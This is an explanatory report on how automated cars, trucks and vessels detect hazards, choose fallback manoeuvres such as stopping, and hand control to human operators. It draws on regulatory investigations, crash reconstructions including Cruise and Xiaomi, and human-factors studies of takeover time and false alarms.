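The Tesla cases concerned cruise control and the company's more advanced driver assistance, not emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at motorway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla, though it said that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect. Drivers typically overrode the braking by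 pressing the accelerator. An empty robotaxi has nobody to do that, so the lack of collisions is only limited reassurance for driverless vehicles.

Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests that radar had been preventing some false alarms, but NHTSA did not identify the switch as the cause. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the braking, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity also affected how many people complained, so the counts do not measure how often the cars braked.

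The Honda and truck investigations concern automatic emergency braking, which can brake much harder. NHTSA upgraded all three to an engineering analysis, which Carrier Management (2024) describes as a required step before the regulator can demand a recall. The larger Honda investigation includes reports of 93 injury incidents. According to NHTSA, Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limitations, while many customers said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes the smaller Honda investigation, which includes reports of eight injuries.

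The trucks have the highest share of reports that involve a crash, about 7%, although people are probably more likely to report a false halt if it ends in a crash. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) also lists 13 reports of injury and one involving a death. The manufacturer, Daimler Truck, said the vast majority of false activations were very short and reduced speed by five miles per hour. NHTSA said drivers described everything from brief partial braking to a complete stop in the travel lane. Staged braking can limit the harm from most false alarms, but a false detection that lasts long enough can still trigger the final stage.

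How often a system brakes falsely also depends on its design. On the same truck models, another supplier's system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims than Daimler's Detroit Assurance systems. In its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Daimler for its required false-positive rate, its ROC curve and the thresholds for each stage of warning and braking. Developers of hazard classifiers should expect similar requests and keep these records from the start.

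### Tests for false activation

The US standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks tests for both missed detections and false activations. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the text in the federal government's online code, a vehicle has to brake for other vehicles and pedestrians without hitting them. It must also pass two tests in which it should not brake hard:

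- It drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick.
- It drives at 80 km/h between two parked dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

Testers run each scene with and without the driver braking. The vehicle fails if its automatic system adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. A car that slowed at 2 m/s² while rechecking a detection would pass. So would one that lost 10 miles per hour over three seconds, as in the mildest Tesla complaints.

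Both scenes take place in daylight on a dry surface, without low-sun glare or the overhead bridges and signs that truck drivers complained about. The eCFR text sets no limit on false activations per hour or per kilometre, and a few passes over a steel plate could not measure such a rate. The standard generally prohibits an off switch, so most drivers could not disable a system that kept braking unnecessarily.

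Most manufacturers have to comply from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this deadline to 1 September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). NHTSA said current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. As of 5 December 2026, the proposal is not final, so the 2029 deadline still applies.

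The car industry has opposed the rule since 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that its main trade group predicted the rule would "frustrate drivers" and challenged it in court, and that the case was on hold as of April 2026. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay". NHTSA is asking manufacturers and the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, and will accept comments for 60 days after it publishes the proposal in the Federal Register.

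## Choosing what the machine does while it waits

Once the system has confirmed a hazard, the machine must perform a fallback manoeuvre until a human has control. Designers can choose one of five basic manoeuvres or combine several, for example by having the machine slow down and then pull over.

### Five responses to a hazard signal

| Response | Safer when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | The hazard is close ahead, or the sensors have become unreliable | Traffic behind hits the vehicle or cannot get past |
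| Slow down | The hazard is distant or uncertain | The machine is still approaching it |
| Pull over | The sensors work and the roadside is clear | Someone is beside or under the vehicle |
| Hold position on water | The vessel is outside the danger area | The thrusters injure a diver, or another ship approaches |
| Move away | The hazard is spreading, or the vessel is already too close | The escape path leads to another hazard |

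Stopping in lane needs the least information. Pulling over also requires the software to detect whether a cyclist is alongside, where the kerb is and whether the space is free, which is difficult with failing cameras. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) criticise robotaxis for stopping too readily, but agree that a car with a mechanical fault or degraded sensors should stop as soon as possible.

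Slowing down is an easy way to give the human more time. If the taxi slows from 50 to 20 km/h, its braking distance at 4 m/s² falls from 24 metres to 4 metres.

A vessel that only cuts its engines in a half-knot current drifts about 77 metres in five minutes. Station-keeping prevents this drift. Moving away works best when the vessel has detected the hazard early, because at one knot it needs at least 97 seconds to move 50 metres farther from a fire.

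### Overruling the planner

The hazard signal must be able to force whichever response the designers choose. Many driving systems generate several possible paths, score each one and follow the best. If the hazard signal only adds braking to the list of candidates, the system may score another path higher and follow that instead.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports such a case from a driving simulator. AutoAgent0 is a supervising layer that checks the plans of an existing driving model before the car follows them. For comparison, its developers also fitted the driving model with a simpler safeguard based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the minimum-distance rules. When animals crossed the road, the RSS safeguard requested braking, but the car followed the driving model's plan, which had a higher score. The car braked later and still had a collision.

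The scoring formula explains how this can happen:

score = gates × (5 × time gap + 5 × progress + 2 × lane position) / 12

The gates fall to 0 if the software predicts an imminent collision, a close call with a pedestrian or a path that leaves the road. The time gap and lane position each score 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Progress is the distance the plan covers divided by the distance a car would cover at 5 metres per second, capped at 1.

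For a car travelling at 10 metres per second with four-second plans, driving on scores 1 if the software predicts no conflict. Braking at 4 m/s² covers only 12.5 of the expected 20 metres, which gives a progress value of 0.625 and a score of 0.84. A plan that ends on the hard shoulder gets half marks for staying on the road, which lowers the braking plan's score to 0.42 at most. The formula therefore penalises both of the usual fallback manoeuvres for cars, braking and pulling onto the hard shoulder.

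The scoring software selects braking only when it predicts trouble for the plan to drive on. A separate hazard signal therefore cannot change that choice. Detecting a diver's flag, for example, would have no effect, because no term in the scoring formula depends on what the flag means.

A designer can fix this by deleting, before scoring, every plan that continues towards the hazard, capping the speed, or giving the hazard signal its own connection to the brakes. In the scene with the animals, AutoAgent0 blocked forward motion and kept the car stopped while they crossed. It also brakes whenever no plan passes its checks, and this emergency braking doesn't need a minimum score.

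When a signal has this much authority, every confirmed false alarm stops the vehicle needlessly, so the threshold and the confirmation rule matter more. Staged braking can limit the effect, but designers also have to decide what ends the stop. The RSS safeguard released the brakes after three safe updates in a row, a reasonable rule when an animal has left the road. For the cones, a few frames without a detection may only mean that a lorry is blocking the camera's view, so the taxi should wait for a human or a more thorough check. Human controls should override both the planner and the hazard signal, as the joystick does on the vessel that Christensen and colleagues tested.

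### How Semantic Lookout picks a path

Christensen and colleagues call the software that chooses their vessel's fallback manoeuvre Semantic Lookout. It starts when an alert arrives, normally from the anomaly monitor, and works from a single image taken by a forward-facing camera:

1. A model called eWaSR marks each pixel as water or not water, which produces a "water mask".
2. The software measures how far each water pixel is from the nearest pixel that isn't water.
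3. It draws many short, straight paths from the bow to points in a fan-shaped area ahead.
4. It discards every path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of anything else.
5. It keeps up to 15 of the remaining paths, chosen so that their end points are well spread out, and numbers them on the image. Number 0 means station-keeping.
6. A VLM receives the numbered image. It returns one number, along with a few words on what is in the scene, what that implies and what the vessel should do.
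7. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot or holds its position.

Geometric checks keep the vessel off the quay, and the VLM interprets the scene. If the mask is accurate, even a badly mistaken VLM can only send the vessel along a path over open water. But the mask doesn't show a diver below the surface, so a path straight over the diver can pass every geometric check, and only the VLM can rule it out.

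The 40-pixel margin also represents different distances in different parts of the image:

margin in metres = 40 × distance from the camera / focal length in pixels

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the margin would be 4 metres for an object 100 metres away but only 40 centimetres for one 10 metres away. The margin is therefore smallest where the vessel has the least room to correct a mistake. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a range sensor, such as radar or lidar, to a production system.

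The vessel holds its position and the system notifies the control room if the VLM takes too long, returns an error or gives an answer in the wrong format, or if no path passes the geometric checks. In the offline tests of the chosen action, the software queried the VLM three times and needed at least two matching answers, so three different answers also led to holding position. On the water, it queried the VLM only once.

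A vessel that cannot interpret its surroundings can sensibly hold position in an empty harbour, but if its internet connection fails beside a burning quay, holding position is a poor response because it keeps the vessel next to the fire.

The selector chooses only once per alert. It fixes the paths to positions on the water when the alert arrives, so they don't shift while the VLM is working. But another boat may enter the chosen path before the vessel sets off. Christensen and colleagues also assume that the vessel starts from rest. A vessel under way at five knots would cover about 40 metres during a 16-second wait for the VLM, so it would need to slow down or stop first.

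### How well the selector chose

The scene-understanding scores for the 40 harbour scenes, 0.83 for the best fast model and 0.87 for the slower settings, measured only the written descriptions. To test the chosen action, Christensen and colleagues showed the same numbered images to at least 11 people per scene. Each person marked all the options they found acceptable and picked the best one. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the people shown that scene marked it.

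| Method | Acceptable choice | 95% interval | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout, three votes | 68% | 52–80% | 48% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 35–65% | 13% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31–60% | 38% |

Semantic Lookout made an acceptable choice in 27 scenes (68%), compared with 18 for always holding position. The intervals overlap, and the nine-scene lead could shrink in a larger test. The 68% is also probably a little high, because Christensen and colleagues chose the best of 21 model settings using the same scenes they report results for. That setting, GPT-5 with low reasoning, took about 16 seconds. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took 6.7 seconds and made an acceptable choice in 60% of scenes.

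In about a third of the scenes, the selector chose something that too few people found acceptable, partly because a general description is easier to get right than a specific path. To follow the advice "keep well clear of the buoy", for example, the VLM has to work out which of 15 lines on the image does so.

In the human ratings, holding position fell short of the 60% mark in 22 of the 40 scenes. That share would probably be lower among everyday alerts, because the raters saw only one camera image per scene and the team had picked scenes in which meaning matters.

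For the ten scenes with fires, Christensen and colleagues simulated the vessel's movement and measured how its distance from the fire changed.

| Response | After 10 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout | −0.3 m | +1.1 m | +3.5 m |
| Hold position | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Furthest to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −2.9 m |
| Keep course | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −4.3 m |

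Semantic Lookout did best on average after a minute, but the average gain was small, at 3.5 metres. More than half of that came from one scene, in which the vessel ended up 19.5 metres further from the fire. In another scene it ended up 0.9 metres closer. All the paths lead forwards, so the vessel can't back away from a fire ahead of it, and the average distance shrinks slightly during the first ten seconds.

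For the five runs with the real vessel, the team used GPT-5 with medium reasoning because it had done well on flags in the offline test. Five runs of one scenario, each with the alert raised by hand, can't establish how often the selector would choose badly.

The VLMs' weak recognition of diver's flags and people in the water matters most, because a bad path in those scenes could kill someone. The fires and warning signs, which make up half of the 40 scenes, were easier, but those were the scenes edited with an image model. The added flames may be easier to spot than a real fire and don't reproduce effects such as smoke drifting in the wind. All the scenes come from one sheltered harbour, and the study doesn't cover night, rain or glare.

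Christensen and colleagues recommend using a model that responds in under ten seconds, querying it again as the scene changes, and using a slower model only when there is time.

### Vehicles that stop in the way

For road vehicles, the standard fallback is a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The software can do this exactly as intended and still cause trouble for everyone else. Tandon and colleagues compiled 11 public reports of this happening, mostly from San Francisco and Austin.

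In March 2026, according to their account, a robotaxi stopped in the roadway near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew. Emergency workers had to move the car. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked traffic lanes. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in front of buses and streetcars. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over, but some still partly blocked the road, including a ramp.

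A car that pulls over may therefore still be in the way, and stopping can shift the risk to people outside the car. A collision count would omit the Austin ambulance incident because nobody hit anything. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise emergency scenes and obey police officers' gestures and spoken instructions. They report that some robotaxis already respond to traffic police. In one study, a gesture classifier was right almost 97% of the time, but the study used controlled conditions and a limited set of gestures.

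The collection can't show how often stopping does harm. Tandon and colleagues call it a small sample and note that no central system records these incidents. The collection also leaves out stops that prevented a crash. Only seven of the 11 reports clearly concern a vehicle that stopped or blocked the way. The others include a car that drove without headlights and one that drove away from police officers.

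The eleventh report describes the Cruise crash. Tandon and colleagues attribute the additional harm to a sudden stop, but the detailed reconstructions show that the car caused it by starting to move again.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what the car did next.

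| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h; its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by slowing the car |
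| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. The software slowed the car because the car wasn't moving as commanded, but never identified a person underneath.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the car would often pull over out of traffic but in other cases would stay where it was, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have kept the car stationary, but the software recorded a side impact and made the car pull over. Cruise later added that a map error had contributed, because the software had failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

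The software also had evidence that should have prevented the movement. It had tracked the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her, and it braked for an unidentified object that it was designed to treat as a possible pedestrian. The car's body hid much of her from the lidar near the moment of impact, but her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without clearance from remote staff. He writes that the software should locate every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who could be under the vehicle, before the car moves.

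The remote staff connected quickly but couldn't have prevented the movement, which began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision, even if the car blocks a lane. The rule used for thresholds supports this recommendation. If dragging a person is 100,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane for one more minute, moving at once is the better choice only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 100,000. When the car has just hit an object that its software can't identify, the software has no basis for an estimate that low.

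*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to public criticism of cars that had stopped in traffic and blocked lanes. This is conjecture, since the redacted investigation report gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. But other companies face the same pressure and could repeat the error if they write rules to clear lanes quickly.

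Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was.

### Stopping by default

The best argument for stopping by default is that it depends on fewer judgements that could be wrong. A stationary car can't drag anyone or steer into a cyclist, and the scene changes more slowly for the person taking over. Stopping is also easier to test than a set of escape manoeuvres, each of which can fail in a different way.

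AutoAgent0's developers measured part of this trade-off on 200 simulated routes with unusual hazards, adding their system's components to a driving model one at a time.

| Setup | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63% | 0.445 |
| Rejects unsafe plans and brakes | 60% | 0.095 |
| Also corrects errors in the detected objects | 74% | 0.050 |
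| Also manoeuvres around blockages | 83% | 0.145 |

Replacing unsafe plans with braking removed almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the number of completed routes. Adding manoeuvres around blockages raised the completion rate but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone. *AutoAgent0* reports that in a separate test on 34 routes, the strictest checks eliminated collisions, but 12 routes ran out of time, compared with two at the normal setting.

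The simulation makes stopping look worse than it would be for a machine that can call a human. In these tests, a car that stalled behind an obstacle got no help and the route counted as a failure, but on the road a remote assistant could suggest a way past. The simulation also makes the manoeuvres look better than they would be on the road, because it paused while a VLM chose between them, typically for about four seconds. A taxi at 50 km/h covers 58 metres in that time. As *AutoAgent0* acknowledges, the results don't show protection during a delay of that length on a real road.

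Stopping by default can create a hazard or prolong one. A stationary car can obstruct an ambulance, and a vessel that holds its position can remain in the path of a ship or next to a fire. Sudden braking also endangers whoever is behind. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a recall notice covering 1,194 Cruise vehicles, describes software that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear.

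Treating stopping and staying stopped as separate decisions would resolve much of the disagreement. Most of the evidence for stopping concerns the first few seconds, when the machine knows least about the hazard, but most complaints are about the following minutes, when the car is still in the lane although the danger has passed or someone could have checked the scene. A reasonable rule for the taxi is to stop when its path is unsafe or uncertain, stay there until a human or a reliable check confirms that nobody is close to or under the car, and then clear the lane promptly. After a collision, the check should always involve a human.

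A taxi needs a separate rule for places where even a short stop can do serious harm, such as level crossings, fire station exits and narrow ramps. Designers can mark these places on the taxi's map so that it enters them only when it has a clear way through. A vessel instead needs a default for each type of hazard. It could hold position for an unidentified object well ahead, but back away from a fire if it has sensors to check the water astern.

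## Handing control to a person

A person answering a takeover request must notice the alert, understand the scene, decide what to do, make a first input, and steady the machine until the danger is over. Researchers usually stop timing at the first input, but the handover window runs until the person has effective control, so it is normally longer than published takeover times.

### First input and effective control

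UDV, the accident research body of Germany's insurers, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. According to UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, when a takeover request ended a highly distracting drive, 90% of them had looked back at the road after 3 to 4 seconds. It took 6 to 7 seconds for 90% to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds for 90% to have switched off the automation. A driver could do all of this without knowing what was in the next lane.

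Researchers also disagree about when to stop timing a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that some studies stop when the driver touches the wheel and others at the first deliberate input, generally a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. They prefer the deliberate input because the time people take to get their hands and feet in place changes little between situations and may be mostly reflex.

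Even a deliberate input may come well before the danger passes. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases from their recordings of Level 2 driving in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, time-to-collision then fell below its lowest value in the five seconds before the switch-off. The median time until the conflict ended was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of the conflicts lasted more than five seconds. These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and many had begun to brake or steer before the assistance switched off, so someone who had been reading would probably need longer.

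The 78.5% figure makes the drivers look worse than they were, though. Time-to-collision starts to rise only when:

braking relative to the vehicle ahead > closing speed² / gap

When the gap to the vehicle ahead is 40 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, a driver must brake at more than 2.5 m/s² for time-to-collision to start rising immediately. Half that braking is enough to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will therefore avoid the collision, although time-to-collision keeps falling for the first 1.1 seconds. The conflicts that lasted more than five seconds are better evidence of slow recovery.

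*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, more weaving in the lane and moderately more crashes. Drivers may have reacted quickly because they had little time, so the speed itself did not necessarily cause the crashes. Even so, a developer cannot show that drivers responded well by reporting only their response times.

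### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the main collection of measurements, combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study to show the effect of changing one thing at a time.

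| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
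| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, so these averages partly measure how long people chose to take. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers may not have needed 20 seconds. A one-second response to an imminent crash also doesn't show that one second is enough. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

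A participant who has just done one takeover is a second faster at the next. But a car owner may go months between requests, so the slower first attempt is the better guide to how quickly owners will take over.

The two meta-analyses disagree about the effects of urgency and traffic. Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times in urgent situations and longer ones in traffic. The 51-study review found that urgent requests were associated with takeover times about 37% longer, and heavy traffic with shorter ones. The studies define urgency and traffic differently, which may explain the conflict, but designers should not assume that people will take over faster when a situation is urgent.

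Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are skewed, with some people needing much longer than average. In one study they cite, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times were skewed in the usual way, about one in twenty would need nearly 8 seconds or more just to make the first input.

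Most of this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But the drivers were probably trained testers watching the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how an owner watching a film would respond.

Liang and colleagues also compared the time researchers recommend giving drivers with how quickly the drivers in those experiments responded. Drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds on average, which left another 6 seconds of the recommended time to understand the scene and complete the manoeuvre.

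### How long people take on water

Takeover times have been measured far less often on vessels than on road vehicles. Christensen and colleagues cite the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, by Shyshova and colleagues in 2024, which suggested that a takeover lasts more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. That figure is for a person who is already in the control room.

A crew member elsewhere on the ship needs minutes to take control. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they needed, when called by a junior officer, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. This is indirect evidence about taking over from automation, but in both cases the person takes over a ship that has been running without them.

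| Situation | Average time needed | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls in general | 2.9 minutes | Not asked |
| Routine calls | 6.1 minutes | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

Captains reported coming no faster for the most stressful calls, even though those calls left less time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains come as quickly as they can for any call and judge its urgency only when they arrive. Experience made no difference to the times they reported. The longest times were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call.

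These are recollections from a small group, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a console doesn't have to make. The captains could also learn what was happening from the officer steering the ship, whereas an operator who takes over from software has only the alarms and displays. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective, and 11 called them ineffective.

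Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had gamers and professional navigators supervise vessels remotely in a simulator. Participants were given either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, which were limits set by the experiment, not measured response times. Participants did worse with 20 seconds, without decision-support software, or when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Neither group did better overall. Monitoring passively for half an hour instead of five minutes affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. A real watch lasts much longer than half an hour, so this is weak evidence that boredom is harmless.

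### After many false alarms

The participants in all these studies have reason to take the alert seriously. Operators of a taxi that sends about 100 false alerts for every real one may learn to disregard them.

People can learn two habits from an alarm, which psychologists call compliance (acting when it sounds) and reliance (relaxing while it is silent). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed detections mainly reduce reliance because people start checking the scene for themselves.

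In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, so they ignored many real ones. An operator who did the same with the taxi's alerts would answer about one in 100. In practice, an operator is more likely to answer slowly or carelessly than to ignore alerts, since answering them is the job and a stopped car stays stopped until someone does.

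Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared false alarms with misses in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

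Experienced professionals may cope better. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts warning US air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close, about 45% of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored real alerts or answered more slowly. The controllers could see the traffic on radar and had often acted before the alert. A remote operator who first sees the scene when the alarm sounds can't act before it, so the student experiments may be the better comparison.

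The effect of a false alarm on trust also depends on whether people understand why it happened. Lees and Lee tested collision warnings in a driving simulator in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (2007). Alarms with no visible cause reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms with an understandable cause increased both. An operator shown cones stacked on a parked lorry can see why the taxi stopped, but an operator told only that the scene is unfamiliar may not.

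Early alerts can cause the same problem. Liang and colleagues cite a warning from Huang and Pitts that drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm and not respond. The extra time helps drivers who believe the alert, but not those who look up, see an empty road and go back to reading.

Overall, the evidence suggests that frequent false alarms harm everyday attention more than occasional misses do. This does not mean developers should accept more misses, because these experiments measured how people behave around an alarm, and a miss can injure someone before anyone can respond.

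### Five operators and a diver's flag

Christensen and colleagues interviewed the five people who took over their vessel during the harbour runs. All five came from inside the organisation, and two had driven boats, but none had done so remotely. Each was told to imagine being a captain ashore in charge of ten ferries. After a short practice, they waited beside the control station until the software had chosen its fallback manoeuvre and the vessel was moving. They were not told that the hazard was a diver's flag, and had to work out what was wrong, take control and steer to the nearest dock.

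All five recognised the problem to some extent and reached the dock without a collision. They also agreed that the system was better than no guidance. The interviews were more critical of the display:

- Several operators couldn't tell whether the software was steering the vessel or only suggesting a path.
- The upper screen showed the camera view and the explanation, and the lower one showed the map. People who watched one missed information on the other.
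- They were unsure when the system had first detected the hazard, although the map showed this.
- The software did not track the hazard continuously, which made it harder to judge whether the chosen path would stay clear.
- They found the explanation too long to read while deciding what to do.

The explanation had three parts, each limited to 15 words. Reading 45 words takes about 11 seconds, which may be acceptable for a vessel moving at one knot but not for a car on a motorway.

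The interviews are useful for finding faults in the display but can't show how well a handover works in normal service. The operators knew an alert was coming, did not have to notice it, and had only one vessel to deal with. The study did not report takeover times.

### Designing the alert

Much of what the operators asked for is easy to provide. Christensen and colleagues recommend always showing who has control, with a clear notice whenever that changes. They also recommend marking the hazard, its distance and the vessel's path directly on the camera image, where the operator is already looking, and keeping the map for the wider route. The text should be short, with more detail available on request.

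For the dive buoy, the alert might read "Diver flag, 40 metres, right. Vessel steering left." This includes the hazard, its position and the vessel's action. Because the alert names the hazard, the operator can check it against the camera image, which would not be possible with general advice such as "keep clear".

The alert should include sound or vibration, which saved 1.41 seconds in the studies of drivers. It can also come in stages. A soft tone and a marked image could accompany the first gentle braking, followed by a spoken warning once the system confirms the hazard, and a call to a second person if nobody responds. *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (2024) proposes a staged design for river traffic. Staging lets people look early without having to act on every weak signal. But if the first stage sounds several times an hour, operators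 will learn to ignore it, so it needs its own false-alarm limit.

### Blending the joystick with the software

On their test vessel, the *milliAmpere1*, Christensen and colleagues did not switch abruptly from software to joystick. They mixed the two commands:

τ_d = (1 − α)τ_m + (0.5 + 0.5α)τ_h

Here τ_m is the force that the software commands, τ_h is the force that the human commands with the joystick, and τ_d is the combined command sent on to the thrusters. The blending factor α rises from 0 under automatic steering to 1 under full manual control. Suppose the software commands 100 newtons forward and the operator commands 100 newtons backward:

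| α | Combined command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | τ_m + 0.5τ_h | 50 newtons forward |
| 0.5 | 0.5τ_m + 0.75τ_h | 25 newtons backward |
| 1 | τ_h | 100 newtons backward |

Christensen and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing the human at least 50% authority. More exactly, at least half of the joystick command always gets through. At α = 0, all of the software's command also gets through, so if both push forward with 100 newtons, the combined command is 150 newtons. An operator who instead pulls back with the same force as the software only weakens the forward push. These opposing commands cancel out at α = 1/3, and the operator overpowers the software only above that value.

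How long this lasts depends on the transition time T. While the joystick command is above a set minimum, α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over T seconds. If T were 3 seconds, an operator pulling back against an equal forward command would need a second to reverse the push. A vessel moving at one knot travels about half a metre in that time. On a faster machine the delay could matter a great deal, and a designer could skip the ramp whenever the human and the software push in opposite directions.

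The gradual change avoids a jolt and returns the vessel to automatic control if the link to shore fails halfway through. It also gives some protection against accidental override. A light touch below the minimum nudges the vessel but does not start the transition, and a knock lasting 0.3 seconds would raise α only to 0.1 if T were 3 seconds. A higher minimum would prevent more accidental overrides but could also keep a hesitant operator from taking control.

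Once the joystick command has stayed below the minimum for T seconds, α starts to fall, and after another T seconds the software has full control again. An operator who centres the joystick to let the vessel drift could hand control back without meaning to. The display should count down to the handover, or the operator should have to confirm it. Confirmation would need an exception for a lost link, when nobody ashore can confirm.

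The MASS Code calls for an override that gives the human control immediately. Christensen and colleagues consider that their joystick meets this provision because it affects the vessel at once. A stricter reading would require full control at once, which the ramp does not give.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three university students. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. On 1 April, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data.

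| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assistance switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Car warns of mild driver distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | Brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier; last recorded speed before impact about 97 km/h |

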